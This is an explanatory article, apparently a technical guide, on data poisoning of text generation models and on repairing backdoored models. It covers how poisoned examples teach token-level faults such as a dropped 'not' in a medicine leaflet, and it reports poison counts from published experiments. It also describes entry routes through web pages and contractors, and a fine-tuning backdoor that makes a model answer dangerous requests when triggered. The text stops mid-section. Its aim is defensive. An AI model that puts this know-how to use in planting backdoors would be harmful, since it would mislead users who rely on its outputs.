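# Data poisoning attacks on text generation models and how to repair a model after training

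## Data poisoning, triggers and repair: the basic ideas

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a model that writes text, the effect can be very small. The model may translate, summarise and answer questions normally, but leave out a "not" or insert a name that doesn't belong when the input is about one subject or contains one particular word. Repairing such a model requires some knowledge of how it produces text, who contributed to its training data, and which metrics describe the fault.

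### Text, one token at a time

A text generation model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, depending on how the developer chose to split text. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as examples of word fragments that can each be a token. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

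Write $x$ for the input and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the output. The probability that the model answers $x$ with exactly $y$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before position $t$. The last token is a special end marker, so the model predicts when to stop in the same way it predicts any other token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) writes this marker separately in its formula. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same factorisation for machine translation and dialogue, though its formula has a sum sign where it should have a product sign.

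A model can get one factor wrong, and so one word, while getting the rest right. Suppose a model translates medicine leaflets (the numbers here are invented). The source sentence contains a negation, and after "This medicine is" the model normally gives "not" a probability of 0.97. On inputs with a particular feature, it gives "not" 0.05 and "safe" 0.94. The output then reads "This medicine is safe for children", which is fluent, correct apart from one token, and dangerous. A token-level fault is an error that drops, inserts or replaces one or a few tokens and leaves the rest of the output mostly normal. Later text can still be affected, because each token the software picks becomes context for the next. If a sentence loses its "not", later sentences may repeat or build on the error.

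*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to raise the probability of each next token in the training text, given the tokens that precede it in that text. This procedure does not distinguish altered examples from correct ones.

### The stages of training, and who can add data

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, labels this material "low quality" and "large quantity" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to follow instructions from a much smaller set of requests with good answers. Preference tuning uses judges' comparisons of answers to make the model more likely to give the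 kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on preference comparisons, in which case preference tuning and reinforcement learning are one process. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answers.

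Anyone who can publish a web page has a chance of reaching pre-training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, and an attacker could be among them, though Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pre-training, which outsiders can reach through the web, and later stages, which an attacker can poison only with access to some later part of the pipeline.

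That access may not be hard to get. NIST notes that developers may deliberately collect instruction data and human feedback from large numbers of people, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists upvoted Reddit comments and judgments by other AI systems among the sources of preference data. For reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes rules that compare the model's output with a reference answer. Developers then have to guard the prompts and reference answers, because if a reference answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for matching it.

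A defender can also receive a model that has already been poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains a model on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Someone who downloads weights from a public repository usually can't tell which happened.

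A repair is any change to the weights, or to the way the software picks tokens (decoding), made after training to remove a backdoor. It is different from "posttraining". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses that term, as is common, for the stages after pre-training.

### Backdoors, triggers and target behaviours

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input has a certain feature. That feature is the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the target behaviour. In the leaflet example, the target behaviour is omitting the word "not". The trigger might be a drug name, a topic, a style of writing or the length of the source text.

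Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, divide triggers into concrete ones, such as a fixed string of characters, and "meta-triggers", which are properties of the text such as its syntax. They divide target behaviours the same way: inserting a specific word is concrete, while inserting an insult in any wording is not. A token-level fault has a concrete target behaviour, but its trigger can be of either kind, and a search for odd strings will miss a trigger that is a topic. They also describe attacks in which nobody adds anything to the input, because the fault appears on naturally occurring inputs of a chosen kind and ordinary users set it off.

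Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give a formal version that also states what a repair should achieve. Let $\tau(x)$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger put into it, $\theta$ the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the weights after repair. The repair should give

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

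The repaired model answers a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and it answers ordinary prompts as before. This assumes that a version of the prompt without the trigger exists, which is true when the trigger is an inserted word but may not be when it is a topic. For example, removing the drug from a question about a certain drug makes it a different question, so the defender needs correct outputs from another source for comparison.

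Terminology varies across the literature. For example, NIST uses "targeted poisoning" for a case where a model summarises wrongly whenever a query contains a certain word, though by the definition above that model has a backdoor. A search for earlier cases of a fault should therefore include both terms.

### Faults that look similar

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because the drop is large. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, contrast wrong labels on training examples, which can lower performance across the board, with backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. How bad the output looks doesn't show which kind of poisoning is present. Souly and colleagues trained models to write gibberish after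 a trigger phrase. Although they called this a denial-of-service attack, it was a backdoor, because the same models wrote coherent text without the phrase.

Malicious text in a prompt does not change the model's weights. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in the text that the model reads while in use, either directly, as the user, or indirectly, in a web page or document that the application fetches. Researchers also use the word "poisoning" for planting text in a database from which an application retrieves documents, although this does not change the weights either. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such attack as "training-free". The remedy for this kind of poisoning starts with the database.

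A quick check is to run the model on the bare input, without retrieved documents or the developer's standing instructions. If the fault persists, the surrounding text did not cause it. If the fault goes away, that text may have contained either a malicious instruction or a trigger. Running the full prompt through an unrelated model helps distinguish the two. An injected instruction has some chance of working on any model that follows instructions, whereas a trigger should have no effect on a model that never learned it.

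### Two rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which that behaviour appears. Suppose a tester translates 200 leaflets that contain the trigger and finds the "not" missing in 184, then translates 1,000 without the trigger and finds the "not" missing in 8. The ASR is 184/200, or 92%, and the false trigger rate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%.

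A fault rate below one per cent on inputs without the trigger may still matter when the trigger is rare. If one leaflet in a thousand contains the trigger, 100,000 leaflets include 100 triggered ones, which yield about 92 faults, and 99,900 others, which yield about 800. Roughly nine in ten of the faults users see would then be on inputs without the trigger, and an engineer would struggle to find a common feature in their complaints. Published rates are similar. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested 1,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration and reports an ASR above 94% throughout, with false activation rates from 0.1% to 1.2%.

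Computing an ASR requires a rule for what counts as the target behaviour. Fendley and colleagues define the ASR as the average, over the triggered test inputs, of a success function that returns a value between 0 and 1 for each output. The function is trivial when the target is a fixed inserted phrase. It is harder to define when the target is a missing "not", because a translation can be correct without containing "not", for example if it says "unsafe". The tester therefore needs a reference translation or a human reader.

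The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities, so an ASR reported without the decoding settings is hard to interpret. If the trigger raises the probability of the wrong token to 0.4 and the right one keeps 0.6, software that always picks the most likely token will never produce the wrong one at that point, while software that samples from the probabilities will produce it 40% of the time.

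An ASR should be compared with how often a clean model produces the target output on the same inputs, not with zero. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, used a whole sentence as the trigger in a classifier of film reviews and measured an ASR of 96%. A clean model given the same sentence produced the target label 6% of the time, through ordinary error. Yang and colleagues also proposed the "false triggered rate", in a narrower sense than the one above, to measure how often parts of the trigger set off the backdoor. They inserted three fragments of the trigger sentence into clean reviews. Two set off the backdoor more than 92% of the time, and the third did so 40% of the time.

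Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. A random sample of ordinary inputs will contain few such near-matches, so a model with a low false trigger rate on that sample can still respond to near-matches as if they were the real trigger. It is safer to test near-matches separately and report both figures.

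### What the defender has to work with

The repairs a defender can use depend on what the defender knows and has access to. Kim and colleagues note that some existing defences need the suspect training set, some need the trigger, and some need a second model. The table describes four situations a defender may be in. In all of them, the defender can run the model and change its weights.

| What the defender has | What it makes possible | Where repair starts |
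|---|---|---|
| The trigger, or a set of failing inputs | Measuring the ASR directly; writing correct outputs for inputs that fail | Training on those corrected pairs, or editing the weights against the trigger |
| Some of the poisoned examples | Seeing what they pair with what; looking for more of the same | Unlearning the examples, or retraining without them |
| Only the weights | Testing and inspecting the model without knowing what to look for | Further training on clean data, or methods that estimate the backdoor |
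| The weights and a trusted reference model | Comparing the two models' token probabilities on the same input | Replacing suspect tokens during decoding, or using the reference to guide changes to the weights |

A defender's position determines the choice of repair, but that position can change. A defender who has only the weights moves to the top row by finding the trigger. Looking for it is usually worthwhile because methods that work without the trigger vary in how well they remove backdoors across models and attacks, according to Kim and colleagues. They have some stake in this claim, since their own method needs the trigger. Poisoned examples can also move a defender to the top row if there are enough of them to show what their inputs have in common.

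The method in the bottom row needs a reference model that can be trusted. A natural choice is the base model that the developer fine-tuned to make the suspect one, which works if the poison went in during fine-tuning. If it went in during pre-training, the reference may well have the same backdoor. Both models would then produce the same wrong token, and comparing them would not reveal the backdoor.

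## How poisoned examples teach a model to drop or insert tokens

A model skips a word when it gives the word after it a higher probability. Poisoned training examples can teach the model to do this whenever the trigger is present, while leaving the rest of the sentence mostly unchanged. Researchers have planted errors this small in translation models with a few dozen poisoned examples in some experiments, but failed with a thousand in others. Much of the difference comes from how often the training data also contain the correct output.

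### How a word goes missing

Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a trigger adds $\delta$ to one token's logit and leaves the other logits alone, that token's probability changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

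Suppose a model is writing the line "Do not take with alcohol" for a medicine label. After "Do", a clean model gives "not" a probability of 0.98, "take" 0.01, and all other tokens the remaining 0.01 (the numbers in this example are illustrative). Suppose the trigger adds 7 to the logit of "take". Since $e^7$ is about 1,097, the probability of "take" rises to 10.97 / (0.99 + 10.97), or about 0.92. The probability of "not" falls to 0.08, although its logit hasn't changed. The software then picks "take", which leaves "not" out of the line.

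The software then runs the model on "Do take", and the model adds "with alcohol". If a clean model had started with "Do take", it might still have warned against alcohol, for instance by writing "Do take care not to drink alcohol". A poisoned model is less likely to do this because the poisoned examples contain the whole faulty line, so training on them also raised the probability of "with" after "Do take".

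A shift smaller than 7 can also work. If the software always picks the most likely token, any shift above $\ln 98$, about 4.6, removes the "not" every time. A shift of 4 gives "take" a probability of 0.36, so software that samples would drop the "not" on roughly a third of triggered inputs, while software that always picks the most likely token would keep it.

Training builds this shift gradually. The usual loss for one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the training text. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the derivative of this loss with respect to that token's logit is $p_i - 1$ for the token in the text and $p_i$ for every other token. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction from its derivative. A poisoned example in which "take" follows "Do" therefore pushes "take" up with a strength of 0.99 and "not"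 down with a strength of 0.98. A clean example pushes "not" up with a strength of 0.02, because the model already predicts it. At the start, one poisoned example pushes about fifty times as hard as one clean example.

If the model began to drop "not" everywhere, its loss on the clean examples would rise, and their gradients would oppose the change just as strongly. The loss stays low on both the clean and poisoned examples only if the model drops the word on inputs that resemble the poisoned ones and keeps it on the rest, so training favours whatever feature separates the two groups. That feature may be the exact trigger or only something close to it, and the second case is one source of false triggers.

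### Inserted words, replaced words and early endings

The same arithmetic covers the other token-level faults. The table uses illustrative numbers throughout.

| Fault | Correct text | Faulty text | Token that gains | Normal probability | Added to its logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped token | Do not take with alcohol | Do take with alcohol | "take" | 0.01 | 7 | 0.92 |
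| Inserted token | Take one tablet daily | Take one extra tablet daily | "extra" | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Replaced token | Store below 25 degrees | Store above 25 degrees | "above" | 0.005 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Early end | Take one tablet daily. Do not exceed this dose. | Take one tablet daily. | the end marker | 0.02 | 7 | 0.96 |

An inserted word often starts from a lower probability than the word that follows a dropped word, because nothing in the input calls for it. This is why "extra" needs a shift of 10 to reach a probability of 0.92, while "take" needs a shift of 7. The model also has to return to the normal sentence after the insertion, which is easy here because "tablet" follows "extra" as naturally as it follows "one".

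An early end also changes only one token, but it can do the most damage because the software generates nothing after the end marker. In the table, the missing text is a warning, and the remaining text is a complete and correct sentence.

### Experiments with replaced words and early endings

Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, planted single-word faults in models that translate English into German and Czech. In each poisoned pair, the English sentence contained a certain surname, and the translation had a slur in its place. These pairs made up 0.02%, 0.1% or 0.2% of the training data, which for the German set of 4.5 million pairs is roughly 900, 4,500 or 9,000 examples.

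At the lowest rate, a German model trained from scratch produced the slur on 90.3% of triggered test sentences, and at the highest rate on 96.7%. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match reference translations, fell by at most 0.03 from a clean score of 28.01. Only 91 sentences in the standard test set could carry the trigger, too few to give a reliable percentage, so Chen and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets in which the surname occurred naturally. On those tweets, the slur appeared 88% to 94% of the time.

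A model that had already been trained to translate on clean data was harder to change. Further training on data with 0.02% poison gave a success rate of 31%, and 0.2% gave 77%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had too few updates to learn a word pairing that was absent from its earlier training data. They used the same design for news summaries, with the BART model and a dataset of 287,000 articles. Across translation and summarization, they report success rates above 90% on multiple datasets and models.

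The trigger also spread to words that no poisoned example contained. Chen and colleagues poisoned three surnames ending in "son", with 1,000 examples each, and the model also produced the slur for 12 other words with that ending. With 2,000 examples per name, it did so for 51 other words. Poisoning only one of the names never had this effect, even with 10,000 examples. The tokeniser makes "son" a separate token in these names, and three different beginnings were apparently enough for the model to link the slur to that token. An engineer who finds one trigger word should also test other words that share a token with it.

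In another experiment, Chen and colleagues paired the surname with the end marker at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The tweets averaged 22 tokens, and their translations averaged 8. The effect depended heavily on the surname's position. When the surname was the second word, 88% of outputs stopped there, compared with 74% for the third word and 53% for the fourth. When the surname came first, no output stopped there, and the translations were nearly as long as the inputs.

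Making the model write a whole fixed sentence was harder than changing one word. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of pairing the surname with the sentence, and the best worked on 53% of the tweets.

Of these experiments, making the output end early is the closest to dropping a word, but it removes everything after a certain point. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the other studies discussed below tried to remove a single word, such as a negation, from the middle of a sentence, so they provide no measured success rate for the "Do take with alcohol" fault. The arithmetic above suggests that dropping a word may need a smaller shift than inserting one. But "not" is very common, so training data contains many correct examples of it, which could make it harder to drop.

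### Faults spread over the whole output

Some backdoors change many tokens slightly rather than changing one token a lot. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, trained BART on 226,711 BBC news articles so that its summaries became more positive whenever the article contained a chosen name. A separate sentiment model scored the triggered summaries about 50% more positive. ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and a reference summary, fell by only about 5%. Without the trigger, both scores were almost the same as the original model's.

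Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's examples of triggered summaries include an inserted token and a factual contradiction, though they describe the summaries as valid alternatives with a different slant. In one example, "a lion" becomes "a badass lion". In another, Michelin agrees to buy a company for an undisclosed sum in the normal summary and for £1.5bn in the triggered summary of the same article. The two summaries can't both be faithful to the article, and a small drop in ROUGE doesn't reveal the contradiction.

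This was also not strictly data poisoning, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed an attacker who controls training and can use the sentiment model's score as part of the loss. They argue that an attacker who could only change the data would have to write positive summaries of many articles by hand to get the same effect. That argument, made in 2021, looks weaker now that a language model can write those summaries.

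Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, relied on data poisoning alone. They fine-tuned four open models, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, to write short or long summaries on request. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, they added a harmless-looking phrase to the request and supplied the long summary as the answer. They measured the effect with the inflation rate, which is the average length of a model's responses to short-summary requests containing the phrase, divided by the average length of its responses to the same requests without it.

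The trigger made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on a set of legal cases and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on news articles. The same phrase changed the length by less than 7% in models trained on clean data, so the phrase itself was not the cause. The difference between the datasets roughly follows the training examples, in which the long summaries were about five times the length of the short ones for legal cases and about three times for news.

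The triggered summaries were long and expensive but still good, and the extra text was not filler. Li and colleagues had a language model rate each summary's consistency with its source from 1 to 5, and the triggered summaries scored slightly higher than the ordinary short ones in every combination of model, dataset and trigger.

A small change in the end marker's logit after each sentence can make summaries much longer. As a simplification, suppose a model ends its summary after each sentence with probability $h$, so that the average summary has $1/h$ sentences. If $h$ falls from 1/2 to 1/12, the average goes from two sentences to twelve. This requires lowering the logit by only 2.4 at the end of every sentence. An engineer who looks for one position with a wildly wrong probability could miss this fault.

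Li and colleagues also tried a trigger that honest users would type by accident. They trained models to respond briefly to "Tersely summarize the above text" but poisoned some examples that used "Briefly" in place of "Tersely". The poisoned models then wrote long summaries for many other synonyms too. Poisoning caused only part of the extra length, since clean models also wrote noticeably more for those synonyms, but the poisoned models wrote much more than the clean ones.

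### How many examples a translation fault needs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained German-to-English models to insert one word and replace another. One set of poisoned sentence pairs translated German words for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant", and the other translated German phrases for helping refugees as "stop refugees". The clean training set had about 200,000 sentence pairs. The attack succeeded at least 65% of the time with 32 poisoned pairs, or 0.016% of the data, and more than 60% of the time with 16. They counted a success only when the exact faulty phrase appeared in the output.

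Xu and colleagues got those figures after removing every correct translation of the target phrase from the training data. This is a fair model of a new name or a rare term, but not of a word like "immigrant" in normal use. When they put 16 correct examples back, they needed about twice as many poisoned ones to reach a success rate of around 80%. They call this competition between correct and faulty translations a collision.

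The loss function explains why collisions matter. Suppose the training data contain $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ correct examples of a phrase, and the model can't tell the two groups apart by anything else in the sentence. The total loss on the disputed token is $-n_p \ln p - n_c \ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the faulty translation, and it is smallest at

$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

When Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and correct examples, the attack's success rate rose as they went from 16 to 128 to 1,024 of each, although this formula predicts a constant probability of one half. The formula describes a model that has fully fitted its data, and a handful of examples may be too few for that. With 16 of each, the rest of the model's training probably still favours the ordinary translation. A defender who adds verified correct examples to protect a phrase should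 therefore add many more of them than any plausible number of poisoned ones.

In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied a less direct case, in which the poison is text in only one language. Developers often have far more English text than translated pairs, so they use a technique called back-translation. They run English sentences through an English-to-German model and add the resulting pairs to the training data of their German-to-English model. If the first model drops an English word, that word has no German counterpart in the new pair. The second model learns to insert the word if it trains on enough of these pairs.

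Translation models drop words even when nobody attacks them. Wang and colleagues put the word "reprobate" before "Albert Einstein" in an English sentence and had two commercial systems translate it into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out "reprobate". A missing word in a deployed system is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless someone shows that the omission occurs with a particular trigger.

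The reverse case, where the answer omits a token that the input contains, should matter to anyone who trains on another model's outputs. If a translation model skips a "not" and developers use its output as the correct answer, the next model is trained to drop the negation. Wang and colleagues did not test this direction, but the training loss works the same way in both.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained small models on 200,000 translated pairs and 200,000 English sentences, with 1,024 poisoned English sentences added. Simply inserting the unwanted word gave very uneven results:

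| Faulty phrase | Times the noun occurs in clean data | Poisoned sentences that lost the inserted word in German | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "madman Van Gogh" | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| "flat earth" | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, about 32 of the 1,024 "flat earth" sentences lost the word "flat" in German translation, compared with about 17 for "wholesome cigarette". The "flat earth" attack had more of the examples that teach the model to drop the word, but it hardly worked because "flat" and "earth" are both common in the clean data, and the correct examples outweighed the poisoned ones. When Wang and colleagues used only poisoned sentences whose German translation lacked the inserted word, the success rate for "flat earth" rose to 40.1%, so frequent correct translations make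 a fault harder to teach but don't rule it out.

In a larger test, with 5 million translated pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 poisoned sentences made up about 0.02% of the English text. Plain insertion succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Poisoned sentences whose German translations left out the word produced the fault in 43% of tests, even when each clean translated pair counted eight times in training.

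Wang and colleagues found it easier to teach a model to insert a word right after a name than before it. This fits next-token prediction, because a word after "Albert Einstein" always has the same two words to its left, while a word before the name can follow anything.

### Near-constant counts in larger models

Until recently, researchers usually stated the amount of poison in pre-training as a percentage of the data. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need far more poison for a model trained on far more text, and large models would be safer. Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training data, in what they describe as the largest pre-training poisoning experiments so far.

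Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, which made 72 models.

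Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the resulting gibberish by the rise in perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

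The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried a second target behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But when poisoned examples made up a large part of each batch (the group of examples behind a single weight update), the attack required more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of separate updates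 also matters.

The fine-tuning experiments targeted a more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer dangerous requests that contained the trigger and to refuse an equal number of similar requests without it. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, both for dangerous requests and for language switching.

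These results are strong evidence against relying on clean data to dilute the poison. Doubling the clean data does not halve the poison's effect, and a group of suspicious documents can still be dangerous when it makes up a tiny percentage of the training data. The results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a model drop a "not". Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

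One reason for caution is that the same number of poisoned documents can carry very different amounts of training signal. A gibberish document contains about 650 random tokens on average, so 250 such documents give the model about 160,000 chances to learn the target behaviour. A document with one missing "not" gives it one chance, plus whatever the altered words after it add.

The second reason is that correct examples of the same input compete with the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues used artificial triggers that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so adding clean data added almost no competing examples. But if a drug name or a common topic appears once in every million tokens, a training set ten times larger holds ten times as many correct examples of it. The collisions that Xu and colleagues found would then grow with the dataset, and the number of poisoned examples needed may no longer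 stay nearly constant. Xu and colleagues also tested systems trained on 30 million sentence pairs and report success rates over 50% with poisoning rates such as 0.006%. That rate would amount to 1,800 pairs, which is a smaller share than in their first experiments but a much larger number than 32. This is only a rough comparison, because the two set-ups differ in other ways.

Thirty-two poisoned examples were enough for a rare phrase in a small translation model, but 1,024 were not enough for "flat earth". Someone investigating a fault therefore can't treat 250 as a reliable threshold.

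### How poisoned data arrives

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft security report about coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

Attackers can poison a training dataset through pages on the open web. To test how well ordinary quality filters protect a translation dataset, Xu and colleagues put correct and faulty sentence pairs into copies of bilingual news pages. They then ran a widely used tool that collects translations from websites, with its filter on a strict setting. The tool accepted 42% of the correct pairs and 35% of the faulty ones. A filter like this checks whether two sentences look like translations of each other, and a pair with one wrong word mostly does. For pre-training data, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate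 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a commonly used open dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

Li and colleagues also consider public instruction datasets, which can bring poisoned examples into fine-tuning data just as outside contractors can. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents carrying out tasks on real websites. A malicious instruction on one of those websites can change what the recorded agent does, and the altered recording then becomes a training example without anyone tampering with the dataset itself.

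The success rates above all come from researchers who poisoned their own models. None of these studies documents a token-level fault that an attacker placed in a deployed product, so they provide little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

A checkpoint can contain a backdoor that didn't come from training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one that Microsoft researchers made by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, and adds that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. Searching the training data would not reveal such a backdoor, because it wasn't made with poisoned examples.

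## Why ordinary testing misses the fault

Developers usually test a text generation model by running it on a sample of inputs and averaging a score. A model with a backdoor can pass this test if the trigger is rare, because the sample may not contain it. Even if the sample does contain the trigger, the model can still pass, because a single wrong word hardly changes the average and looks like the mistakes that every model makes.

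### The chance of seeing nothing

Let $q$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let $a$ be the ASR. Leaving false triggers aside, a randomly chosen input shows the fault with probability $qa$. The chance that $n$ such inputs show no fault at all is

$$(1-qa)^n \approx e^{-nqa}$$

Suppose the trigger is a drug name that appears in one leaflet in 100,000, and the model drops the "not" from 90% of the leaflets with that name. Then $q$ is 0.00001 and $a$ is 0.9, and a tester who checks 10,000 leaflets has a 91% chance of never seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs to check about $3/(qa)$ leaflets, or 333,000.

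In the table, the ASR stays at 90% while the frequency of the trigger varies. The middle column is based on 3,003 sentences, the size of the English-German test set in Sun and colleagues' translation benchmark.

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Chance that 3,003 test sentences show no fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 3,300 |
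| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 333,000 |

These figures assume that the test inputs are a random sample of what users will send, but many test sets are not. If the test set contains no leaflet about the drug, $q$ is zero there, and running the same set on every new version of the model will never reveal the fault. The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove after a repair.

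### One word in 25,000

Even if a test sample of 1,000 sentences, each 25 words long, happens to contain a triggered input, one missing word is only one word in 25,000.

BLEU compares runs of one to four words in the output with the reference translation. The 1,000 sentences contain 94,000 such runs, and one missing word can stop at most ten of them from matching. For a model that scores about 28, this lowers the score by roughly 0.015 points. Even nine missing words would lower it by only about 0.14 points, and retraining the same model with a different random seed can easily change BLEU by more than that.

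ROUGE is no better at detecting the fault. If a model's summary lacks one word of a 25-word reference summary, the share of reference words it contains falls by 4 percentage points. Averaged over 1,000 summaries, the drop is only 0.004 percentage points if the other 999 are unaffected.

The fault in the medicine label example from the previous section barely changes perplexity. The trigger lowered the probability of "not" from 0.98 to 0.08, which raises the loss on that token by $\ln(0.98/0.08)$, or about 2.5. Averaged over 25,000 tokens, this adds 0.0001 to the loss and raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.001. Checking tokens one by one doesn't help much either. A model with a perplexity of 10 gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 0.1, so 0.08 is not unusual.

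Some newer metrics use a trained model to judge a translation. *$M^2PO$* (2025) examined two of these, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, on a benchmark of omissions and hallucinations, and described a "Zone of Uncertainty" where the translation covers between 30% and 80% of the source. A translation that lacks one word in 25 has lost far less than the translations in this zone.

The fault is even harder to detect in open-ended tasks. A translation should have the same meaning as its source, so a careful reader can check it. Sun and colleagues point out that in dialogue, one input can have several good replies with different meanings, so a reply with a missing or added word may just be another good reply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoored model can be correct and still differ from a clean model only if the task has more than one correct output. Their clean summarization model scored only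 41.63 out of 100 on the single-word version of ROUGE, so its summaries differed a lot from the references even without a backdoor.

Human readers may also let the fault through. The annotators for *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) were told not to mark every omission as an error, since a good translation often leaves something out. An annotator who follows this advice could excuse a planted omission. The problem is greater with summaries, because summarizing requires leaving things out. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters described more omissions of useful details than inaccuracies, but they also often praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant parts of the conversation.

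### Ordinary omissions, additions and glitch tokens

A tester who notices a missing word must still decide whether it is an accident, like the omissions that Wang and colleagues found in commercial translation systems. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports omission rates for systems in WMT24, the 2024 round of a yearly translation competition. Human annotators labelled 0.2% of the characters as omissions for one language pair and 1.1% for another. At those rates, a tester checking a 25,000-word text would have to distinguish the planted omission from 50 to 275 words' worth of ordinary ones.

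Other recent studies report omissions as a share of all errors, and the share varies widely:

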